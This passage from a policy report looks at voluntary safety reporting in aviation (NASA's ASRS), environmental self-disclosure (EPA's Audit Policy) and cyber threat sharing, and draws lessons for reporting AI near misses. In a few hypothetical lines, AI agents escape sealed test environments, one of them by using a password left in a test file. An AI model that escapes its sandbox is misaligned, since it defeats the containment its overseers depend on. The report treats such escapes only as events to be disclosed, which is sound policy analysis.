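- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
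- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The waiver matters only when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. If nobody else noticed the mistake, confidentiality is enough to protect the pilot. The waiver is hard to exploit repeatedly because the FAA's finding stays on record and rules out another waiver for five years. Pilots can still send NASA as many reports as they like.

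### What the reports achieve

NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month.

Some reports lead directly to fixes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. This was the second such report, and after NASA passed on the warning, the FAA changed its procedures. In 2023, after another NASA alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake an unused piece of pavement for part of the taxiway.

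Other reports are useful only in combination. NASA says these reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

Alerts have not increased in proportion to reports. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts in its first three months, or one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. Pilots may have reported the most obvious hazards first, and many reports now may be precautionary, which NASA encourages with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!"

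Someone has to read every report. Connell told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports were fully processed. Full processing includes contacting the person who filed the report and adding a summary to the public database.

### Did immunity cause the reporting?

The United States has tried several combinations of immunity and confidentiality. The programs before 1975 covered only near midair collisions.

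| Period | Who received reports | Protection from penalties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1959 | Civil Aeronautics Board | The board would not use the report, but could act on other evidence | The board ended the program because new reports repeated old findings |
| 1968–1971 | FAA | Full immunity for everyone involved | The FAA called the reporting successful |
| From 1972 | FAA | None promised | Reports fell "dramatically", according to Eisenbraun |
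| 1975–1976 | FAA | Immunity for people who reported, with exceptions | Little result |
| 1976–1979 | NASA | Immunity for everyone involved, with exceptions | More than 5,000 reports a year |
| Since 1979 | NASA | Waiver only for the person who reports, on stricter conditions | About 32,000 reports a year by 1997 and 106,087 in 2023 |

The FAA ended immunity at the end of 1971, which looks like a direct test of the policy. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explains that the agency had introduced immunity because it believed fear of punishment was keeping people silent. It later extended the policy twice. Eisenbraun says so few reports followed the end of immunity that the FAA abandoned the program, but he gives no counts. He also says immunity lasted about a year, when it lasted four. His account draws on a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation groups were defending immunity.

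The FAA gave a different reason for ending the policy, saying that later reports only confirmed what it had learned from the first year's. It did not return to strict enforcement. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still encouraged reports and promised a "positive rather than disciplinary" response. Reports may well have fallen because immunity ended, but without counts nobody can say by how much.

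Reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over the program in 1976, which is better evidence for the effect of a trusted recipient than for the effect of immunity. Eisenbraun treats the rise as support for immunity, but the FAA's earlier, unsuccessful program had offered immunity too. The larger changes were that reports now went to an agency with no power to punish, and that aviation groups recommended the system to their members.

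In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Pilots' groups and members of Congress objected, and the FAA settled for a narrower waiver that protected only the person who reported.

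Reporting grew enormously under the narrower waiver, so it evidently didn't depend on complete immunity. The new rule may even have increased the number of reports. Before 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, but afterward a captain and copilot who made a mistake together each had to file one to be protected.

Report numbers also change for reasons unrelated to immunity. A collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and reports to ASRS of near midair collisions rose by 46% the next year (Shuch, 1993, *Near Midair Collisions*). In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, total reports to ASRS fell by 39%. Poor record-keeping can also create a false trend. After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA cited falling numbers of near collisions as a sign of safety. The agency later found that it had failed to log many of them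 and raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589, according to Moore's 1987 testimony to Congress, *Aviation Safety*.

Denmark is often cited as stronger evidence. A 2001 law let Danish air traffic controllers report their own errors without punishment, and reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds. But the law also made reporting compulsory and kept the reports confidential, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

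### Reporting your own mistakes

Pilots will report some dangers without immunity. In 1985 they sent the FAA 758 reports of near midair collisions, though the agency could pursue anyone it found in violation. ASRS received only 333 that year. Shuch notes that most near-collision reports reveal no violation, so the pilots who filed them usually had little to fear.

Immunity probably matters more when people have to describe their own errors. About 70% of the early ASRS reports contained information about human error. A NASA official told Congress in 1979 that people often reported mistakes to ASRS that they wouldn't tell anyone else about. The same may be true of AI developers. A company would be more willing to report that criminals had misused its model than that its own staff had ignored a warning.

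Even with immunity and confidentiality, most near misses probably go unreported. Shuch estimated the share reported to ASRS by counting how often both pilots reported the same near collision. From 1983 to 1989, ASRS received reports of 2,680 near collisions, and both pilots reported only 55 of them. That number would have been much higher if pilots usually reported near collisions.

Shuch concluded that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) captured about 2% of near collisions. His formula gives each event one chance of being reported, although each involves two pilots. Accounting for both pilots implies that each reported about 4% of near collisions and that ASRS received reports of about 8%. The true share could be lower, because a frightening encounter makes both pilots more likely to report.

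ASRS can find hazards from such a small sample, but it can't measure how common they are. The same would be true of a voluntary system for AI. If reports of agents escaping their test environments doubled in a year, the agents might have become more dangerous, or developers might have become more willing to report.

### Protection from an employer

Pilots and mechanics also worry about how their employers will respond to a report. Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which representatives of the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union review reports together. A version for charter companies received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

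Airlines' voluntary reporting programs depend on an agreement between the airline and its staff. In 2008, American Airlines and its pilots' union let their program lapse after a dispute over when the company could discipline pilots who reported. Other US airlines suspended programs around that time over similar disagreements. The FAA's willingness to waive penalties was not enough to sustain the programs when pilots feared punishment at work. Pilots could still report to NASA, which would not give their names to the airline.

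### When a company reports itself

An AI developer is more like an airline than like a pilot. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) lets airlines and other regulated aviation companies disclose their own apparent violations. A company can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

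Under the FAA's self-disclosure program, unlike NASA's reporting system, the regulator learns who broke the rule. That lets the FAA check the repair but makes disclosure riskier. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns companies that the FAA may deny them the program's protection if it doubts their qualifications, and could even shut them down.

The FAA can also be too lenient. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of dozens of Boeing 737s. The disclosure program required it to stop the violation immediately, but Southwest kept flying the planes for about another week, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. Two FAA inspectors reported the problem and testified to Congress in 2008. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine that year, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

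The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the local FAA office had become too close to Southwest. The office had accepted repeated disclosures of similar violations without making sure that the airline fixed the underlying cause. Under those conditions, a company can use disclosure to avoid fines while continuing to break the rules.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose Matrix, our imaginary developer, reports that its agents can reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. If the regulator waives the fine and never checks that Matrix fixed the problem, Matrix can report a similar problem six months later and expect another waiver. The inspectors who exposed the Southwest case understood aircraft maintenance and had access to the airline's records. An AI regulator would need staff who understand AI systems and have access to developers'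 records.

### Would it work for AI?

Immunity was valuable to pilots because the FAA had the power to take away their licenses. AI engineers don't have licenses, and their companies usually face no fine for a near miss, so a similar waiver would offer them little. It also wouldn't protect the companies from lawsuits or competitors.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI developers. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report with the names removed could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual training method or a very large computing cluster might identify one of them. When NASA's reporting system began, aviation groups insisted on removing airline names and aircraft models from its database. A reporting system for AI could remove the equivalent details and still share some lessons, such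 as that an agent escaped by using a password left in a test file. For other failures, removing the identifying details would also remove the information that made the report useful.

The small number of developers is less of a problem for finding hazards. The Las Vegas procedure changed after two reports, and one report about the approach to Dulles might have saved Flight 514. If several developers used the same faulty software to contain their agents, a single warning could help them all.

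Aviation also gives people stronger personal reasons to report than AI development does. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash can frighten customers away from every airline. If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, its developers may be nowhere near the victims. Developers do have some common interest in preventing a major AI disaster, because one could bring public anger and strict new laws for the whole industry. But until that happens, a company may gain more by keeping a useful safety lesson from its competitors.

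Existing AI schemes copy only parts of the aviation model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020 and inspired partly by aviation, relies largely on news stories, so it lacks most of the near misses that companies keep private. The members-only exchange that Kolt and colleagues propose would capture those, but someone would have to know which companies had contributed, even if the reports were anonymous.

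A closer copy of ASRS would let individual employees report to an independent body that had no power to punish anyone. An engineer at Matrix could describe a near miss without asking the company's lawyers, and the body could combine that report with others before issuing a warning. The engineer's main risks would be dismissal and a lawsuit for revealing company secrets, so the law would have to protect them from Matrix. The existing whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would leave out many near misses, including some that another developer could learn from.

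## What did companies report when pollution penalties were reduced?

Since 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. The policy resembles the FAA's offer to airlines but reaches many more companies. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Researchers who compared the violations companies reported in the early years with those EPA found itself showed that about nine in ten of the reported ones were paperwork violations.

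### What the policy offers

A federal environmental penalty usually has two parts. One recovers the money a company saved or earned by breaking the law. The other, called the gravity part, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity part.

Suppose a factory saves $200,000 by putting off a required filter, and the gravity part of the penalty would be $800,000. If an inspector discovers the violation, the factory owes $1 million. If the factory finds it through a regular audit and meets all the policy's conditions, it owes only the $200,000 it saved. If it finds the problem by chance but meets the other conditions, EPA waives 75% of the gravity part, and the factory owes $400,000.

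For the full reduction, EPA requires a company to:

- find the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance;
- find it voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- report it in writing within 21 days;
- report it before the government would probably have learned of it anyway;
- correct it within 60 days in most cases, and repair any harm;
- take steps to prevent it from happening again;
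- have no similar violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five;
- have caused no serious harm or imminent and substantial danger, and broken no specific order or settlement;
- cooperate with the agency.

The 21 days begin when any employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't extend the deadline by waiting for their lawyers to reach a conclusion. EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that meets the conditions, but individual employees can still be charged.

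EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) gives two reasons for recovering the profits from violations even when companies report them voluntarily. Companies would otherwise have an incentive to comply late, much as taxpayers would pay late if they owed no interest. Law-abiding companies would also lose business to competitors that had saved money by breaking the rules.

EPA refused relief under the exclusion for serious harm fewer than a dozen times through 2020, including one case in which a release forced people to evacuate and another in which an employee died. Companies with serious violations may not have applied.

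EPA's Audit Policy remains in force in 2026. Companies report most civil violations through a website that settles some routine cases automatically, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*. The Trump administration emphasizes the policy's continued importance in its "Compliance First" approach to enforcement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

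### Batteries and missing forms

By 2000, EPA judged the policy a success. About 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of users who answered a survey said they would use the policy again. But companies that avoided a penalty had good reason to be satisfied, and the number of disclosures doesn't show whether the disclosures mattered.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) tested this by comparing two sets of EPA records from 1994 to 1999. One contained about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy. The other contained violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement, about 16,700 of which had a recorded type.

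| | Disclosed by companies | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

These percentages imply that companies disclosed about 290 violations other than paperwork failures, while ordinary enforcement found about 13,800. One rule, which requires companies to notify authorities about hazardous chemicals, accounted for 58% of the disclosed violations. EPA almost never cited it in ordinary cases.

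The telephone company GTE made one of the largest disclosures, reporting 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and the other 89 were for missing diesel spill plans. Ten other telecommunications companies then settled about 1,300 violations, again mostly reporting failures.

Three such cases account for 1,493 of the 3,400 disclosed violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70% still involved reporting. The fines suggest that most of the disclosed failures were minor. Even among violations of the same rule, the disclosed ones usually carried smaller fines. Missing paperwork can still be dangerous, though, because firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a burning building.

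Some companies did report more serious violations, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorized facilities or failing to install required air pollution controls. But paperwork violations still made up a large share of disclosures long after the study ended. In 2018, more than half of the roughly 545 annual disclosures through EPA's website involved emergency planning and related rules, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

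### Why serious violations stayed hidden

The way the policy sets penalties may explain much of this pattern. A company that reports still has to pay back its profit from the violation, while a company that stays silent pays the whole penalty only if EPA catches it. The factory with the missing filter would pay $200,000 if it reported. If it stayed silent and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it would pay only $100,000 on average.

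Pfaff and Sanchirico state this as a general rule. If EPA waives the whole gravity part of a penalty, reporting saves a company money only when that part's share of the total penalty is larger than the chance of escaping detection, regardless of how large the total is.

| Violation | Profit the company must repay | Gravity part that EPA waives | Reporting pays if the chance of detection is above |
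|---|---|---|---|
| GTE's unreported batteries | $52,264 | $2.38 million | About 2% |
| Factory that saved $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | 20% |
| Factory that saved $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 80% |

A company saves little by failing to fill in a form, so almost all of the penalty is punishment, which EPA can waive. It may save far more by running a factory without pollution controls. Pfaff and Sanchirico could find how the penalty was split between punishment and the company's savings for only seven disclosed cases besides GTE's. In five of those, savings made up 2% or less of the penalty, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

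EPA still has good reason to recover profits from violations, because full forgiveness would let companies violate the law profitably and confess afterward, as Kaplow and Shavell's model showed. But recovering profits makes companies least likely to disclose their most profitable violations, unless they think they will probably be caught.

An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. Suppose a developer skips a legally required test and earns $50 million by releasing its model a month early. If confessing meant forfeiting that money, the developer would probably stay silent. But if the regulator let it keep the money, other developers would learn that skipping tests is profitable.

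Private lawsuits may also have discouraged serious disclosures. EPA publishes the agreements it reaches under the policy, and many environmental laws let private citizens sue violators. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that a company usually can't be sued over a reporting failure it has disclosed and corrected, but people harmed by illegal water pollution have a better chance of winning damages.

Another possible explanation is that missing forms are cheaper to find than leaks, since finding a leak can require constant testing. One Texas operation had to monitor 140,000 points for possible emissions. A company might also confess to minor violations to seem cooperative and draw attention away from larger ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff about this and got no clear answer.

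Finally, companies may have fixed serious problems without telling EPA. That would still help the environment. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a regulator could encourage it by reducing fines for companies that audit themselves, whether or not they disclose the results. This would be less useful for AI near misses, because other developers would get no warning if one fixed a problem privately.

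In August 2008, EPA announced two initiatives to reverse a recent fall in disclosures and get companies to report more violations that were causing actual health and environmental problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. That month it also introduced special terms for new facility owners, who have less to fear from admitting a violation that began under someone else.

### State laws went further

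Many states offered companies more protection than EPA did. Part of the pressure for this protection came from companies that had reported problems and regretted it. In a well-known Colorado case involving the brewer Coors, and in several others, companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions. They told regulators, who imposed large fines for violations they might otherwise never have found.

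Some states responded with immunity laws, which excuse companies from penalties for violations they report and correct. Some created an audit privilege, which lets a company withhold its internal environmental audit. By August 2001, 20 states had both, five had only a privilege and one had only immunity, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico cite.

EPA strongly opposed these laws and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them. It argued that immunity kept states from imposing penalties that matched the seriousness of a violation. It objected to privilege because an audit may describe the cause of a violation, the extent of the damage and the repairs needed, and a privilege would keep that information from investigators and injured neighbors. Federal courts partly agreed with EPA, refusing to recognize a privilege for environmental audits in government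 investigations.

Such laws can raise or lower pollution. A company that expects protection has less reason to obey the law, but it also takes less risk by looking for violations. If it checks its equipment more often and repairs what it finds, pollution could fall despite weaker penalties.

Privilege can also conflict with disclosure, because it can protect an audit that the company never shows to anyone. EPA's policy, by contrast, benefits a company only if it reports. An AI law that protected internal test results might therefore lead to more testing without more public results. To reward disclosure, the law would have to protect developers only if they shared their findings.

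### The threat behind the discount

The penalty discount has no value to a company that expects never to pay a penalty. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that audited themselves said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of respondents said they would expand their audits in return for lower penalties.

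Behavior seems to match these answers. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, summarize their related study, published in 2008, in which facilities were more likely to disclose a violation under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or selected them for extra scrutiny. They also cite a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel, in which companies that had violated the Clean Air Act were more likely to have reported themselves if they were in industries and regions with many inspections.

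EPA sometimes explicitly warned companies of inspections when it encouraged them to use the policy. In letters to small steel mills, for example, it said that it and the states were about to increase inspections. Facilities that received such offers had to weigh a discount now against a higher chance of being caught later. The discount alone therefore doesn't explain their disclosures, and regulators had to spend money on inspections to make the offer attractive.

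*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found that inspections and enforcement made no detectable difference to whether a company disclosed. The study compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, and most disclosures were again about violations of reporting requirements.

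The comparison group may partly explain this disagreement. Regulators had caught every company in the control group, so they had probably received more inspections than most companies. A comparison between two heavily inspected groups could miss the effect of inspections on everyone else. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that each additional inspection produces more disclosures.

Federal inspections were so rare that many facilities had reason not to report their violations. In 2005, EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities under its rules, or about 2%. About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations that year. State inspectors and private complaints add to the risk of detection, and regulators visit some kinds of facility much more often than others. But a company with a 2% chance of detection would find only violations like GTE's worth reporting.

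The current policy's future is uncertain. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift from adversarial enforcement toward assistance and voluntary disclosure. If companies conclude that they are less likely to be caught, the same penalty reduction will persuade fewer of them to report violations.

AI developers have even less to fear, because state fines are small and incidents on their own servers are hard to detect. The state would need larger fines or a better chance of discovering violations, for example through audits and whistleblowers, before a discount on fines could encourage many reports.

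### Did the companies that confessed improve?

A minor disclosure could still be useful if it showed that a company was checking itself carefully, because EPA could then send its inspectors elsewhere. But not all regulators saw disclosures that way. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a company that self-reported would seem less suspicious, while another thought a mistake in one area probably meant mistakes in others.

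On average, companies that disclosed received fewer inspections afterward. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) also found this, along with evidence that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. So companies may have disclosed partly to avoid inspections. If they kept polluting, the public would lose more from the reduced inspections than it gained from the disclosures.

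*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. According to an earlier version of the study, the data covered facilities across the country that were subject to the Clean Air Act and included inspections from 1991 to 2003. Toffel and Short measured environmental performance by counting toxic releases from abnormal events, such as ruptured tanks and spills.

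The release figures were a useful check on the compliance records. If inspectors visit a facility less often or treat it more leniently, they will record fewer violations there even if nothing has improved. The release figures don't depend on inspectors in this way, but the facilities reported them, so the check wasn't fully independent.

The average also combined facilities with different results. In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental releases and fewer inspections among facilities with clean records, but not among those with a history of violations. The policy apparently helped EPA identify companies that were already fairly careful, but did little to reform the others.

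It is also hard to tell whether the policy caused the improvement. A new, more conscientious manager might be the reason a company starts auditing, discloses a few violations and reduces its spills. This uncertainty matters little to a regulator that only wants to know where to send its inspectors, but more to a government deciding whether to pay for disclosure in the hope of making companies safer.

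An AI regulator would gain less from this kind of sorting because it could inspect every frontier developer. Inspecting a developer less because it had reported some minor problems would also be risky, since the developer might have a serious problem it had not reported.

### A voluntary program to cut toxic releases

EPA also asked companies to reduce pollution without offering lower penalties. Its 33/50 program, launched in 1991, invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were reductions of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined could receive public recognition and technical help.

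Total releases of the chemicals had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the program measured progress from 1988, three years before it began, so it counted reductions that companies had made before they could join. Some companies would also have made their later cuts without the program.

Khanna and Damon (1999) tried to isolate the program's effect in the chemical industry by comparing companies that joined with companies that didn't, adjusting for how likely each company was to join. They concluded that participation significantly reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered companies' current return on investment, though investors expected higher profits in the long run.

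Gamper-Rabindran (2006) reached a different conclusion. Two of the program's 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the Clean Air Act already required companies to phase them out. Once she excluded those two, the program no longer appeared to have reduced emissions in the chemical industry, so much of its apparent success there may have come from the legal requirement.

A reward for AI safety disclosure could also be credited with disclosures it didn't cause. If developers published more risk assessments in 2027, part of the increase would come from the New York and Illinois laws that take effect that January. To measure a voluntary program's effect, the government would have to look at information that no law required.

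### When publication was compulsory

Studies of the 33/50 program rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record that Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers above certain thresholds must report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land each year. EPA publishes the figures for each facility.

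The first figures, released in June 1989, gave investors new information. Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of their release. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most in response to the figures later reduced their emissions more than other companies in their industries. The information had less effect on people choosing where to live. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite a study by Bui and Mayer that found little change in house prices.

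The share price losses suggest why companies had not volunteered the figures. A discount on an average Audit Policy fine of $5,674 would not persuade a company to publish information that could cost it millions of dollars. Compulsory reporting also removed the advantage of staying silent while competitors disclosed.

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's data, 72% of the violations that companies disclosed were of the law that created the inventory, and many of these were failures to file inventory reports. Much of what companies disclosed under the Audit Policy was therefore information they should already have given the government. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties to encourage developers to submit incident reports they had missed.

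Reported releases of the chemicals that the inventory had tracked since its early years fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Other environmental laws became stricter during that time, so publication can't explain the whole decline. Companies could also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so some of the decline may have come from changes in method that lowered the reported figures without reducing pollution.

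De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked the Toxics Release Inventory against EPA's air pollution monitors. For some chemicals, companies reported larger reductions than the monitors detected. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unusual pattern of first digits, which can be a sign of inaccurate data. Regulators can't check an AI company's reports of near misses this way, because no monitor outside the company can detect them.

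## What did legal protection do for disclosure of cyber threats and company risks?

In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. Three years later, only 9 of the 252 participants in the government's warning system were contributing to it. Legal protection seemed to have more effect in the stock market, where technology companies published more forecasts after a 1995 law made it harder to sue over them.

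One likely reason is that the companies had different motives. Many companies were already keen to publish forecasts because investors want them, whereas a company that shares a warning about hackers mostly helps others. In the condition for voluntary reporting set out earlier, a legal shield lowers the added liability *L* but leaves the benefit *B* unchanged.

### What the 2015 act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act after discussing the need for legal protection with companies and others, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act lets companies share two kinds of information with one another and with the government. A "cyber threat indicator" describes an attack or a weakness, such as a malicious internet address, a flaw in a program or a way past a security control. A "defensive measure" is a technique or tool that detects or blocks an attack.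 Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

Suppose Matrix, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, discovers that hackers have built a fake login page to steal its model weights. It sends the page's address to other developers and to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Under the act, as the U.S. Code sets it out:

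- nobody can sue Matrix for sharing the address;
- the exchange with other developers does not violate antitrust law;
- nobody can obtain the address from the government through a public-records request;
- regulators can't use it to take action against Matrix's lawful activities, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules;
- Matrix keeps any trade secret protection or legal privilege that the information already had.

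To be protected from lawsuits, a company that shares an indicator with the government electronically must generally use the DHS channel. The main exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator it has already shared and messages to its own regulator.

The act protects only the sharing of information, not the conduct behind it. If the hackers also stole customers' data, the customers could still sue Matrix for poor security. The shield limits victims' ability to sue far less than Illinois's SB 3444 would have, because they keep their main claim.

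Congress gave companies little reason to share. The act creates no duty to contribute and no liability for staying out. It also does not let federal agencies withhold their own warnings from companies that don't share theirs, or make sharing a condition of a grant or contract. Those limits keep the program voluntary, but they also prevent a federal agency from using the act to run an exchange like the one Kolt and colleagues propose for AI developers, in which only contributors see the reports.

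### Many recipients and few contributors

DHS opened its Automated Indicator Sharing system in March 2016. Participants' computers send and receive indicators through it at no charge. The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the system every two years, and its reports contain these counts:

| Year | Participants, including federal agencies | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
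|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | About 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most participants received cyber threat indicators but did not share any with the government. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with the government in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The rest of the growth in membership came from organizations that wanted to receive warnings.

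A few contributors determined the total number of threat indicators shared. The count fell sharply in 2022 after one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the agency had security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity platform that joined that March, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without its contributions, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so collecting threat information was already part of its business.

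Even the totals are uncertain, because DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not validate the reported jump in them between 2019 and 2020.

Many of the indicators were also of limited use. Some were false alarms, and 11 of the 17 participants the inspector general questioned for the 2020 review complained that the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response. A company cannot learn from an internet address alone who is using it, what they want or how they got into the last victim's network. Companies have more reason to withhold this background than the address, because an account of how hackers got in may reveal their own mistakes.

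The inspector general mostly gave practical reasons for these problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that runs the system, had no dedicated staff for it in 2017 and 2018. The program's manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. Some participants had incompatible file formats, and others wanted training in how to send information back. A delay in agreeing on technical standards held up improvements. By 2024 CISA still had not done enough to recruit members, and the inspector general warned that it depended too heavily on a few of them.

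Fear of lawsuits is not prominent among these explanations. The legal protection may have reduced that fear and left other obstacles in place, or lawsuits may never have been the main obstacle. The figures don't show which, because the system opened after the act passed and there is no earlier record for comparison.

The automated system also handles only part of the sharing. Companies warn each other through industry centers, commercial services and personal contacts, and agencies use email, written reports and meetings. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 across the agencies it covered, and that nobody knew of any harm to Americans' privacy from it. When the DHS inspector general's office last questioned participants, it approached 135. The ten companies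 that replied found the automated system useful, but they were probably among the more satisfied.

### When the protection lapsed

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less without protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests and regulators' use of the information. Information that companies had shared before the deadline stayed protected.

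The inspector general's published counts end in 2024, before the legal protection lapsed, so they don't show whether companies shared less without it. A drop would also have been hard to attribute to the lapse, because a federal government shutdown began at the same time.

Congress restored the protections on November 12, 2025, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* They then expired again for a few days. A spending law of February 3 renewed them until September 30, 2026 and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Backdating helps companies that shared information during the gap, but it comes too late to persuade those that stayed silent.

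Another short-term measure has since moved the deadline to December 11, 2026, so in early December the act was still in force but days from expiring again. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The White House also favors a long-term renewal. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

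Short renewals make legal protection less effective even while it is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies can't easily make long-term plans for sharing if they don't know whether the law will cover them. A company must negotiate agreements, connect its systems and train its staff before it can share much. An AI developer deciding whether to build a near-miss reporting program would face the same problem if Congress renewed the safe harbor a few months at a time.

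### Why Congress made incident reporting compulsory

Under the 2015 act, the government still depended on companies to volunteer information, and two large attacks showed the weakness of that arrangement. In 2020 hackers got into government agencies and many companies through a SolarWinds software update. The government learned of the campaign after the security company FireEye, one of the victims, came forward. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a major East Coast fuel pipeline.

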